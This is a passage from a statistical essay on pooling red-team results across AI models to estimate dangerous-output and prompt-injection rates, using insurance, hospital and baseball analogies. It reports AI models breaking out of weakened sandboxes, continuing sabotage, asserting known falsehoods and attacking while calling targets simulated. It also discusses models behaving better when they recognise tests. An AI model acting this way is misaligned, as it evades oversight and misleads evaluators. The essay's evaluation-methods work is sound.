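Ohlsson gives estimators for the two variances that work like the earlier estimator for VHM. To estimate W, the tester compares each model with its family average and subtracts the variation due to luck. To estimate B, the tester compares the family averages and subtracts the variation expected from differences between models. For INFUSE, the estimates are 0.147 for EVPV, 0.0072 for W and 0.0011 for B.

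The standard deviation of true rates is about 8.5 percentage points among models in the same family and about 3.3 between families, so family accounts for only 13% of the variance. The three GPT-5 models have a standard deviation of 9.4 points, practically the same as for all 19 models.

Even the 13% depends on one doubtful number, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 3.2%. This is the lowest rate in the table, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a cost cap cut the model's runs short and that the figure shouldn't be read as robustness. Without that model, the estimate of B is negative, so it is set to zero. The benchmark also counts successes a second way, by checking for concrete traces of the attack instead of using a language model to judge. With those counts and all 19 models, family's share is about 4%.

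Six families are too few to estimate family's share precisely, and a rough 95% interval runs from zero to about three quarters. The trials also reuse the same tasks and attacks, but that matters less because a design effect of 10 would only lower W from 0.0072 to about 0.0062.

A simple prediction test supports the same conclusion. Predicting each model's rate from the average of the other 18 gives a typical error of 9.7 points, while using only the others in its family gives 10.4. For this benchmark, a tester who had to choose one pool would have done slightly better by pooling all the models.

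The reason is partly that the families are small. If a family has m tested models, each with plenty of trials, their average predicts a new member with an expected squared error of W + W/m, compared with W + B for the average of a large field. The family average is better only if m exceeds W/B, which is between six and seven here, and no family in INFUSE has more than five models. In the competition, three Claude models might be enough, if the closeness of their rates is typical.

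The two studies also use "family" differently. The competition's three Claude models belong to one generation, while INFUSE's GPT family runs from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.4 and spans several years and changes of training. A narrower definition might work better, although GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano are 18 points apart despite sharing a generation.

The results can also define the groups. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (van Rijn, Weber and Merz, 2026) does this in life insurance for employers. It first shrinks the claims record of each of 84 economic sectors, then groups sectors with similar estimates. Without shrinking, small sectors with no deaths end up in the best group, and a single death can move one to the worst. With shrinking, a sector's price factor changed by an average of 7.2% from one pricing year to the next, compared with 14.5% or more for ordinary clustering.

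A red-team tester would have a similar problem grouping a new model that had 20 clean trials. Its raw rate would put it among the safest models, and shrinking that rate first would put it near the middle, whatever its true rate was. Grouping by results needs many models with long records. Even with 84 sectors and years of data, about half of the sectors in the second-best group moved to another group at the next update.

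### Pulling toward a predicted rate

Regression credibility predicts each model's rate from features such as its capability, safeguards and release date, whereas grouping treats a model as either in or out of a pool. The prediction replaces the pooled rate as the complement. The model's own trials still get weight n/(n + K), but VHM now means the variance of true rates around their predictions. If the features predict well, that variance is small, so K is large and the model's own trials get less weight.

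Ohlsson combines such predictions with credibility by alternating between two steps. One step estimates the effects of features like a car's weight and engine power, and the other estimates how far each car model departs from its prediction. The estimates usually converge after three to five rounds.

Adding technical features can greatly change the estimate for an individual car model. One car model with seven policy years and no claims had an estimated claim frequency of 0.96 times the average without the features and 0.55 times the average with them, almost entirely because of what kind of car it was. For a model with 41,275 policy years, adding the features only moved the estimate from 0.74 to 0.75. For another, with about 800 policy years, the weight on its own record fell from 0.86 to 0.70 because the features had explained some of the differences between cars.

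For AI models, the gain depends on which model features the tester knows. In INFUSE, the correlation between attack success and a general knowledge test was −0.28, so the test score explains about 8% of the variance between models. Using the score would raise K from about 18 to 19 and lower the weight of 20 trials from 0.53 to 0.51, so capability would hardly affect the estimate.

The number of steps a model took on the same tasks without an attack was a better predictor of failures, with a correlation of about 0.50. Using it would lower the weight to 0.46. But step count and failure were not related across runs of a single model, so Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that longer runs cause more failures.

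Release date seems to predict rates no better than capability does. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the oldest GPT model in the benchmark, had a lower rate than GPT-5, and the rate for Google's Flash-Lite models rose from 17.6% in version 2.5 to 41.9% in version 3.1. The large effect of added instructions suggests that safeguards would predict rates much better, if testers could record them consistently.

A regression also needs more models than most testers have. With four older models, an equation with three features and a constant will usually fit every rate exactly. The variance around its predictions would then appear to be zero, and the tester would give the new model's own trials no weight.

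### A worked case from self-driving cars

The closest published attempt to pool data by similarity is *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, which uses 648 crashes involving Waymo's self-driving cars over about 116 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. An insurer pricing cover for a new city must decide how relevant each of these four cities is to it, much as a tester must decide which older models are relevant to a new one.

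The crash rates range from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin, with an overall rate of 5.6. The ordinary formula gives each city's own record a weight between 0.12 and 0.46. Austin has the fewest miles and gets the lowest weight, so its estimate is 6.1, close to the overall rate.

The ordinary formula moves every city toward the same average. To give similar cities more weight, the paper divides each city into small hexagonal cells and describes them by their roads, population and past crashes. A small neural network learns to assign nearby positions to cells where human drivers have similar accident rates. The paper averages the positions of a city's cells to get the city's position, then converts the distance between two cities' positions into a similarity score between 0 and 1. Austin and Phoenix score 0.91, and Boston and San Francisco score 0.87.

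These scores enter the hierarchical model as correlations. If San Francisco turns out to be worse than its road features predict, the estimate for Boston rises more than the estimate for Denver. If a city is unlike any of the others, their deviations from their predictions barely affect its estimate, which depends on its road features and the overall level.

To test this, the paper removes one city at a time, fits each model to the other three, and scores how probable the removed city's crash count was under that model's prediction. Scores closer to zero are better.

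| Model | Total score over four cities |
|---|---|
| One common rate for every city | −133.2 |
| Cities differ, all equally relevant | −28.2 |
| Similarity from accident rates of human drivers | −29.6 |
| Similarity learned by the network | −30.2 |
| Similarity from raw features | −30.2 |

The paper describes the first gap as partial pooling beating no pooling, but the losing model gives every city the same rate, which is complete pooling. Most of its loss comes from Phoenix, which had about half the overall crash rate. The result is a good argument against assuming that all units are identical, but it doesn't test whether to ignore other cities' data.

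The learned similarity did no better than treating all four cities as equally relevant. The differences among the last four scores are small, and their order changed with the random seed. With only four cities, one surprising city can determine which method scores best.

In a simulation where the learned similarity was exactly right, the insurer still needed about twelve cities for an 80% chance that one such test would favour it over similarity from raw features. More crashes in the same four cities wouldn't be enough. The number of AI models needed could be higher or lower, but a tester is unlikely to learn from four older models which measure of similarity to trust.

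The regression has the same weakness. It uses six features to explain differences between four cities. Each feature's effect had a prior standard deviation of 0.5, and the posterior standard deviations were still between 0.34 and 0.47.

The predictions for new cities also seem to contain an error. Their medians are 0.7 crashes per million miles for Miami, 1.0 for Denver and 1.2 for Boston, all far below the lowest rate in any of the four cities. The prediction formula omits the effect of the software version, even though the version responsible for about 99% of the crashes is estimated to multiply the rate by about six. This omission affects accuracy more than the similarity between cities, which is the paper's main focus.

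## Testing whether model families are exchangeable

Even with a carefully chosen pool, the credibility weight assumes that the new model's rate comes from the same distribution as the older models' rates. AI models are not literally drawn from a distribution, and the standard justification for treating them as if they were is exchangeability, which is a judgement about what the tester knows.

### What exchangeability means

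A set of rates is exchangeable for a tester if relabelling the models would not change what the tester expects. For example, a tester about to get results for five models with the names removed may be sure that some are far more dangerous than others, but have no reason to expect a higher rate from model C than from model A, so the five rates are exchangeable. If the tester then learns that model C has no output filter, the rates are no longer exchangeable, even though the models haven't changed.

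Models can differ greatly and still be exchangeable, unless the tester knows of a difference that bears on the rate. Two testers with different information can disagree about whether the same models are exchangeable, and both can be right. In the prompt injection competition with 13 models, the participants saw only random names, so the models were exchangeable to them at the start. The models probably weren't exchangeable to the organisers, who knew which was which.

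Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who had worked as an actuary, showed in the 1930s why this symmetry matters. His theorem covers yes/no outcomes first. Suppose a tester regards the trials on one model as exchangeable, and would still do so however many more there were. Then the probability the tester gives to any particular sequence with s successes in n trials must have the form

P(sequence) = ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n − s) dF(p)

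The integrand is the probability of the sequence if the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The integral averages this probability over F, a distribution of possible rates. This model of independent trials with an unknown rate follows from the tester's only assumption, that the order of the trials doesn't matter.

A more general version of the theorem applies to the models themselves. If their rates are exchangeable, and the tester could keep adding models to the pool indefinitely, the rates behave like independent draws from a single unknown distribution, which is the shared distribution in the derivation of Z. The theorem doesn't determine the shape of this distribution, so the rates could be nearly equal or fall into two distant clumps.

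The condition about adding more models also matters, because results can be negatively correlated in a small set of exchangeable models with a fixed make-up. Suppose a developer hands over two models and discloses that exactly one has had its safety training removed. The tester can't tell which, so the two are exchangeable. But a bad result on one makes it more likely that the other still has its safety training, so pulling the two estimates toward each other would be a mistake. This kind of negative correlation can't occur in an indefinitely long series of exchangeable models.

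### Two hidden groups

Suppose that half of all models have a dangerous-output rate of 0.1% and the other half 10%, perhaps because only half have a working filter. The mean is 5.05%, and the two variances are

EVPV = (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.0455

VHM = ((0.1 − 0.001) / 2)² = 0.00245

K is therefore 18.6, and 20 trials get a weight of 0.52. The exact Bayesian estimate comes from comparing how likely the record is in each group. A model with a 10% rate has a 12.2% chance of going 20 trials without a success, and a model with a 0.1% rate has a 98.0% chance. After 20 trials without a success, the probability that the model belongs to the dangerous group is 12.2 / (12.2 + 98.0), or 11%, and the estimated rate is 0.11 × 10% + 0.89 × 0.1% = 1.2%.

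| Successes in 20 trials | Credibility estimate | Exact Bayesian estimate | Chance of being a 10% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.3% | 93% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 10.0% | 99.9% |

The credibility formula is least accurate when there is a single success in 20 trials. A model with a 0.1% success rate would have any successes in 20 trials only 2% of the time, so one success leaves little doubt about which group the model is in. The formula gives that success too little weight, and its estimate is about half as large as it should be.

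The models in this example are exchangeable as long as the tester doesn't know which group each one belongs to. Their shared distribution can have two clumps, and the errors in the table come from approximating the Bayesian answer with a straight line. Exchangeability fails once the tester can identify the groups. After 20 trials with no dangerous outputs, a tester who knows that the new model has no filter should estimate a rate of 10%, one who knows that it has a working filter should estimate 0.1%, and one who doesn't know should estimate 1.2%.

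Real pools can look like this. In FAR.AI's pool, two of the four models had no broad successes. A tester with only four older models could also miss the second group. If the groups are equally common, all four models will come from the same group one time in eight, and from the safe group one time in 16. With 200 trials on each of four safe models, the tester would expect about one success in total. The estimated VHM would then usually be zero, and the first dangerous model tested would get an estimate close to 0.1% even with 2 successes in 20 trials.

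### Models that share a lineage

If rates are exchangeable, every pair of models must be equally correlated, but that correlation can be high. Nearly all developers train on much of the same web text. Suppose this raises every model's rate, including the new model's, by the same few points. The pooled rate already includes that increase, so the tester only needs to know how much models differ around their shared level, which the spread of their results measures.

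Clustered correlation reduces the information that the older models provide about the average rate. Suppose that three of the four older models are versions of one system, with a correlation of 0.8 between their true rates, while the fourth model and the new one are unrelated to them and to each other. Three of the six pairs of older models then have a correlation of 0.8 and the other three have a correlation of zero, so the average is 0.4. Kish's formula for repeated tries at one prompt also applies to models. It gives a design effect of 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, so the four models provide as much information about the average rate as about 1.8 unrelated ones.

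The tester would also underestimate how much models differ. The expected sample variance of the true rates is

VHM × (1 − average correlation)

which here is only 60% of the right value. In the invented pool, correcting for this would lower K from 78 to 47 and raise the weight of 20 trials on the new model from 0.20 to 0.30. The right weight is a little higher still, because the pooled rate is less certain than it seems.

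If the new model is instead a fourth version of the same system, the tester should rely much more on the three earlier versions than on the unrelated model. Hierarchical credibility does this when the tester knows which models are related, but developers don't always disclose that. A developer can train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation, or start from another company's open weights. Either can carry behaviour from one company's models to another's.

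Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for such resemblances in models' mistakes. Their largest dataset has the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks, and every pair was above the random level. In a second dataset, with 71 models, average agreement was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks.

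Some of the agreement was between models known to be related. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and one of them adds vision to a text model closely related to the other. But the figure was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that those two were related. A tester who sorted models by company would have put them in different families.

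Pooling depends on how much of the agreement is general and how much is clustered by company or architecture. In a regression on the 349 models, pairs from different companies and with different architectures agreed about 40% of the time on average. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. A pair sharing both would therefore agree about 54% of the time, and unrelated pairs would show roughly two thirds of its excess over random picks. Most of the correlation is thus compatible with exchangeability. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even across companies, so the strongest current models may resemble one another more than these averages suggest.

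Comparing two models' agreement on wrong answers with the agreement expected from random picks overstates how related the models are, because some wrong answers tempt almost every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for this by using the models outside each pair to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their answers to open-ended prompts together. Corrected agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Relatedness differs between pairs, and a tester can detect some of it from outputs alone. The link is weak, though, with an average rank correlation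 of −0.22 between difference in writing and shared failure after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning.

Forecasting errors seem much more alike across model families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs. These are nearly equal, as exchangeability requires, but they are high partly because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and both models in a pair face the same outcome. If one forecaster gave every event a probability of 30% and another gave every event 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated even though they disagreed about every event.

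These studies are evidence that a model's lineage can be detected in its behaviour and that company names are an imperfect guide to lineage. None of them measured dangerous-output rates, though, and two models can make the same mistakes in a chemistry quiz but differ greatly in how often they help a user make a weapon. The INFUSE results are more relevant to rates under attack, and in those results family explained only about 13% of the variance.

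Errors that a judge model shares with the models it grades can also make a family's members seem similar when they aren't. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, in some cases especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. If a judge of dangerous outputs shared blind spots with other models in its family, the whole family would look safer than it is.

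### Changes from one version to the next

Exchangeability also requires that the order of the models not matter. Order usually matters for successive versions from one developer, because the developer trains each version partly to correct flaws in the previous one.

Anthropic's Mythos models changed a great deal within two updates. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. That is a drop of 3.0 in log-odds, almost as large as the 3.8 gap between the safest and most vulnerable of the 24 models in Gray Swan's contest.

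A tester who relied on the predecessor would have been badly wrong. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 had been through only 20 trials, with one success, and that the tester gave this 5% rate a weight of 0.2 and the Mythos 5 rate of 39% a weight of 0.8. The estimate would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 39% = 32%, about ten times the 3.1% rate in the full test. That error would be on the cautious side, but the same method could also underestimate the danger. If the versions had come in the opposite order, and the newer one had 8 successes in 20 trials, the estimate would be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 3.1% = 10.5% for a model with a rate of 39%.

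Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 3.3% in the same tests, so Mythos 5.2 was much closer to a recent model from another Anthropic product line than to its own predecessor. Grouping models by when they were trained would have worked better here than grouping them by name, but three models are far too few to establish a rule.

Newer versions aren't reliably safer. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to have the same tendency. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A trend estimated for one behaviour may therefore not apply to another, and an adjustment that assumes newer models are safer would have failed for some of these models.

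### Models that recognise the test

A falling rate across versions can also mean that models have become better at detecting tests. If a model behaves well because it detects signs of a test, its measured rate doesn't describe how it would behave in use. If two models differ in how much they do this, their rates aren't comparable even under the same protocol.

Suppose two models each act dangerously in 10% of the runs they take to be real, and never in runs they recognise as tests. If the older model recognises 20% of test runs and the newer one recognises 80%, their measured rates will be 8% and 2%. A tester would count this gap as variation between models and report a fourfold improvement, even though the two are equally dangerous in use. Running more trials would not correct this error, because the measured rates would stay near 8% and 2%.

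*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's measure comes closer to measuring whether a model acts on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method: an investigator reads the model's internal activity during an audit, and a judge scores how far the model's belief that it is in a test shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the upper range of that scale in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

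cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the rate changes as a result. Without that estimate, a tester can't correct an older model's rate to make it comparable with a newer one's. A tester also can't use the 43% in the calculation above, where recognition always prevents the dangerous action, because recognition might instead lead a model to change some other choice or even become more reckless.

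Recklessness is a real possibility. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated replications of the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results for models from other companies, and they recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

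That advice seems right, but it doesn't apply to good behaviour. A success in a recognised test still shows that the model will take the action under some belief about its situation, but a clean run is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model's suspicion that it is being tested might explain the result. A tester who takes both at face value will therefore tend to underestimate the rate for models that are good at spotting tests.

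Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. The essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* says that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw so much test recognition in early checkpoints of Opus 4.6, an earlier model, that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

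### When the number of trials depends on the risk

The formulas for unequal numbers of trials assume that a model's number of trials is unrelated to its rate of dangerous outputs. Testers routinely break this assumption by spending more of their budget on models that worry them, or by testing well-funded developers' models more thoroughly than small companies' models.

Researchers in medicine have long argued about the same problem. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, publishes hospitals' death rates on its Hospital Compare website. To estimate the rates for heart attacks, Medicare used a hierarchical model that adjusted for how ill the patients were and pulled each hospital's rate toward the national average. Small hospitals have few patients, so the model pulled their rates nearly all the way to that average. But small hospitals tend to have higher death rates,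 perhaps because their staff get less practice.

In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) tested the method on 208,157 Medicare heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals, an average of 57 patients each. They grouped hospitals by number of patients and compared the average death rates from Medicare's model with those from an ordinary regression, which doesn't shrink hospitals' estimates toward one another. Medicare's model significantly underestimated deaths at the hospitals with the fewest patients. Adding the number of patients to the model significantly improved its predictions.

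Suppose, for example, that the national death rate is 15%, small hospitals have a true rate of 20%, and K is 100. A hospital with 10 patients gets a weight of 10/110, or 0.09, so its estimate averages 0.09 × 20% + 0.91 × 15% = 15.5%. No single hospital has enough patients to show that this estimate is too low. But 1,000 such hospitals have 10,000 patients, about 2,000 of whom die, while the model's estimates imply only 1,550 deaths. The combined data are enough to show that small hospitals have a higher death rate, but the formula doesn't account for this because it is applied to each hospital separately.

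A committee of statisticians, replying at Medicare's request in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (2012), defended hierarchical models because small hospitals' raw rates are too erratic to publish. The committee opposed using a hospital's characteristics to calculate its expected deaths, because this would excuse a hospital for being the kind of place where more people die. But it accepted using them to choose the average toward which a hospital's rate is pulled, and saw a case for using the number of patients this way.

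That solution is unfair to excellent small hospitals. They can't easily prove that they are excellent, and their estimates are now pulled toward the poor record of other small hospitals. A careful new AI company would have the same complaint if testers pulled its model's estimated rate of dangerous outputs toward the average for briefly tested models. I don't think the complaint is a reason to reject the method, since pulling every small hospital toward the national average is unfair to patients, though less visibly. But it does make better predictors than size worth looking for.

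In red teaming, shrinkage can bias estimates in either direction. If testers run more trials on models they suspect, the briefly tested models are mostly safe, and shrinkage makes them look somewhat worse than they are. If small developers with weak safeguards can afford only brief tests, shrinkage makes the models that most need scrutiny look safer than they are, as it did with hospitals.

The number of trials can also depend on the results themselves. Suppose that a tester attacks each model until the first success and then stops. For a model with a true rate of 5%, the observed rate of one success in n trials will average

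−0.05 × ln(0.05) / 0.95 = 15.8%

because the short runs, such as a success on the second try, produce very high rates. Averaging such records would make the pooled rate three times too high. A Bayesian calculation from the counts doesn't have this problem if the distribution of rates is right, but the usual formulas for EVPV and VHM do.

### Checking the pool against its own results

A tester can look for most of these failures in the older models' results. The most direct check is to leave out one family at a time, predict its average from the remaining models, and compare the error with the size that would be typical if family made no difference. The INFUSE results can be checked this way because they cover 19 models in six families. The typical error for each family can be calculated from the standard deviation of the 19 rates, which is 9.4 percentage points, and the numbers of models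 inside and outside the family.

| Family left out | Predicted average | Actual average | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 18.8% | 26.0% | 1.0 |
| Gemma | 20.0% | 16.3% | −0.5 |
| Qwen | 19.7% | 19.0% | −0.1 |
| GPT | 19.6% | 19.6% | 0.0 |
| Claude | 21.4% | 10.0% | −1.9 |
| Gemini | 18.0% | 25.7% | 1.5 |

Only Claude's result stands out. In six comparisons, an error at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time, and without the doubtful figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude's error shrinks to −1.2. So these results are compatible with exchangeability across families, but also with sizeable family differences, because six families give the check little power. The next table shows how often a standard F test, which compares the spread between family averages with the spread inside families, would detect a real family effect. The calculation uses a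 5% false-alarm rate and treats the models' rates as exact and normally distributed.

| Older models | Family explains 25% of variance | Family explains 50% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 models, two families of two | 8% | 13% |
| 19 models, six families as in INFUSE | 26% | 61% |
| 30 models, ten families of three | 35% | 78% |

With four models, the test is nearly useless. If family explained half the variance, the test would detect the effect 13% of the time, compared with a false-positive rate of 5% if there were no effect. Passing the test is therefore almost no evidence that the models are exchangeable.

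A predictive check asks instead whether the new model's result would be surprising for a member of the pool. The tester calculates how often a model drawn from the fitted distribution would do at least as badly. For the invented pool, with a pooled rate of 6%, a K of 78 and a Beta distribution of rates, the chances for a new model with 20 trials are as follows:

| Successes in 20 trials | Chance of at least this many |
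|---|---|
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 1.4% |

A tester who excluded any model with 4 or more successes in 20 trials would catch a model with a true rate of 20% about 59% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% about 35% of the time. The second model is more dangerous than anything in the pool, yet two times out of three the tester would miss it and shrink its estimate anyway. The check can't detect an unusually safe model, because a third of the pool's own members would also have no successes in 20 trials. The tester should also fit the distribution without the new model, because including it would widen the fitted spread and make its result look less unusual.

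Predictive checks are more useful for the pool as a whole. The tester can simulate many sets of older models from the fitted distribution and compare them with the real set. If the real set has, for example, more models with no successes than the simulated sets do, that would be a sign of two hidden groups. The hospital dispute led to a version of this check that suits short records. George, Ročková and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, noted that nobody can check a prediction for one small hospital against its handful of patients. They added up the predictions for each type of hospital and compared the totals with new data. The results led them to add patient numbers, nursing staff and the ability to perform heart procedures to the model. A red-teaming body with dozens of briefly tested models could do the same, grouping them by developer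 size or type of safeguard.

The last check is to plot each model's rate against its number of trials. In the earlier example with unequal numbers, the correlation is −0.97, because the safest model had 400 trials and the two most dangerous had only 100 each. A new model with 20 trials has fewer than any of them, so the pooled rates of 4.4% and 5.7%, from two ways of weighting those models, may both be too low for it. With four models, though, a correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so a tester would miss a weaker one. With 19 models, the threshold is still 0.46.

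None of these checks can detect whether models recognize that they are being tested if this lowers every model's rate equally, because the results would still look consistent. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separately tested whether models could tell evaluation from deployment. A tester needs that kind of evidence in addition to the counts.

Even a pool that passes every check provides limited assurance about a new family. Suppose a tester predicts the results for six families in turn and none is a surprise. The 95% upper bound on the chance that the next family will be a surprise is still 39%, by the same calculation that gave 13.9% for 0 successes in 20 trials. That bound applies only if the next family is exchangeable with the first six.

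## Limiting the shrinkage when a model may not belong to the pool

With only four older models, the checks on exchangeability have so little power that a tester will often be unsure whether the new model belongs to the pool. Statisticians have several ways to use a doubtful pool while limiting how much it can distort the estimate for an outlier. If the model does belong, each method gives up some of the gain from pooling, which is the reduction in expected squared error compared with using the model's own rate. The share of the gain given up is a convenient measure of this loss.

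### A cap on how far the estimate can move

The simplest remedy is the one Efron and Morris applied to Roberto Clemente, the outlier among their 18 baseball players. They call it limited translation. The tester calculates the shrunken estimate as usual but doesn't let it move more than a fixed distance from the model's own rate. Let x be the model's own result, on a scale where its standard error is 1, let m be the shrunken estimate on the same scale, and let c be the cap. Then

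estimate = m, if m is within c of x

estimate = x − c, if m is lower than that

estimate = x + c, if m is higher than that

For the 18 players, capping the shrinkage at 0.68 standard errors kept 80% of the gain. With the cap, shrinkage could multiply one player's expected squared error by at most 1.52, down from 4.6.

The cap moved Clemente's predicted average from .290 to .351, and he went on to hit .346. But it made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who started the season at .178 and hit .316 after that. Full shrinkage predicted .244 for him, and the capped rule predicted only .218. Munson's poor start was mostly bad luck, but the rule treats bad luck and a real difference the same way. Over all 18 players, the cap raised the total squared error from 5.0 to 5.8, while a looser cap lowered it to 4.5.

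The same cap of 0.68 can be tried on the invented pool, with its pooled rate of 6% and K of 78. Efron and Morris's transformation, √n × arcsin(2x − 1), puts the rates on a scale where the standard error is about 1. For 6 successes in 20 trials, the steps are

arcsin(2 × 0.30 − 1) = −0.412

−0.412 − 0.68/√20 = −0.564

(1 + sin(−0.564)) / 2 = 23.3%

| Successes in 20 trials | Own rate | Full shrinkage | Capped |
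|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 15% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 30% | 10.9% | 23.3% |

The cap is meant for cases like the last row. But in the first row, it also keeps the estimate for a clean run close to an implausible 0%, where the transformation is also least reliable. A safety tester can avoid this by capping only downward moves, so that the pool can raise a low rate freely but can't lower a high one by much.

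If the pool is sound and its rates follow a Beta distribution, the one-sided cap loses about 13% of the gain here and the two-sided cap about 39%. The typical error rises from 2.4 percentage points to 2.9 with the one-sided cap and 3.8 with the two-sided one. Both are worse than the 2.7 from reporting the pooled rate and ignoring the new trials, though the one-sided cap is only slightly worse, so either cap makes sense only for a tester who has real doubts about the pool.

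### Distributions that allow for outliers

A cap on the shrinkage is an abrupt fix. In *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Pericchi and Perez (2026) attribute excessive shrinkage to the usual combination of squared error with light-tailed distributions, such as the normal, which make extreme true values extremely improbable. They propose a heavier-tailed distribution of true values, or an equivalent change in how errors are penalised.

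A result far from the pool's average may reflect an unusual model or unusual luck. If the true values and the luck both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the two explanations are equally good, and the best estimate is halfway between the result and the average. If the distribution of true values has heavy tails, an unusual model is a much better explanation, so the estimate stays near the result. The table shows how far, in standard errors, an estimate moves toward the average under three distributions of true values. The normal and the double exponential have the same standard deviation as the luck. The Cauchy has much heavier tails, but its middle half covers the same range as the normal's.

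| Distance of the result from the average | Move, normal | Move, double exponential | Move, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

With the double exponential, the move levels off at a maximum, which reproduces limited translation without an arbitrary cap. With the Cauchy, the move falls back toward zero as the result becomes more extreme, so the pool eventually has almost no effect. Pericchi and Perez report a smaller squared error on the baseball data than James–Stein shrinkage gives, and their 80% prediction intervals include Clemente's later average, which the conventional intervals miss.

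If the true values were normal, this protection would lose little of the gain, about 3% in this example with the double exponential and about 10% with the Cauchy.

It also does little for a tester with 20 trials. All three distributions give nearly the same answer for a result two standard errors from the average. Four successes in 20 trials is about that far above a pooled rate of 6%, and six successes is about three standard errors above it. A model with a true rate of 20% will average four successes, so its estimate will usually shrink toward the pooled rate about as much as before. The tester also has to choose the shape of the tail by judgment, since four older models are too few to show how often a much worse one turns up.

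### A mixture of the pool and an alternative

The tester can instead put a probability on the new model not belonging to the pool. Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed a statistical model of this kind in 2016 for cancer trials that test one drug on several small groups of patients. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) describes how this exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, works. Each group has some prior probability, usually 0.5, of being exchangeable with the others. If it is, a hierarchical model pulls its estimate toward theirs. If it isn't, its estimate comes from its own prior and data alone. The final estimate averages the two cases, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

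The calculation is short if the pool's distribution is already known. Suppose the pool is the lopsided Beta(0.5, 9.5), which has a mean of 5%, and the alternative is Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Each starts with a weight of one half, and the new model produces dangerous output in 6 of 20 trials.

The first step is to find how probable that record is in each case. Under the flat alternative, all 21 possible counts are equally likely, so the probability is 1/21, or 4.76%. Under the pool it is

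C(20, 6) × B(6.5, 23.5) / B(0.5, 9.5) = 1.16%

where C(20, 6) is the number of ways to place 6 successes among 20 trials and B is the beta function. The starting weights are equal and cancel, so the new weight on the pool is

1.16 / (1.16 + 4.76) = 0.20

If the model belongs to the pool, its estimate is (0.5 + 6)/(10 + 20) = 21.7%. If not, it is (1 + 6)/(2 + 20) = 31.8%. The mixed estimate is

0.196 × 21.7% + 0.804 × 31.8% = 29.8%

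After a clean run, the two probabilities are 56.2% and 4.76%, so the weight on the pool rises to 0.92. The estimate is then 0.92 × 1.7% + 0.08 × 4.5% = 1.9%.

| Successes in 20 trials | Weight on the pool | Full pooling | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
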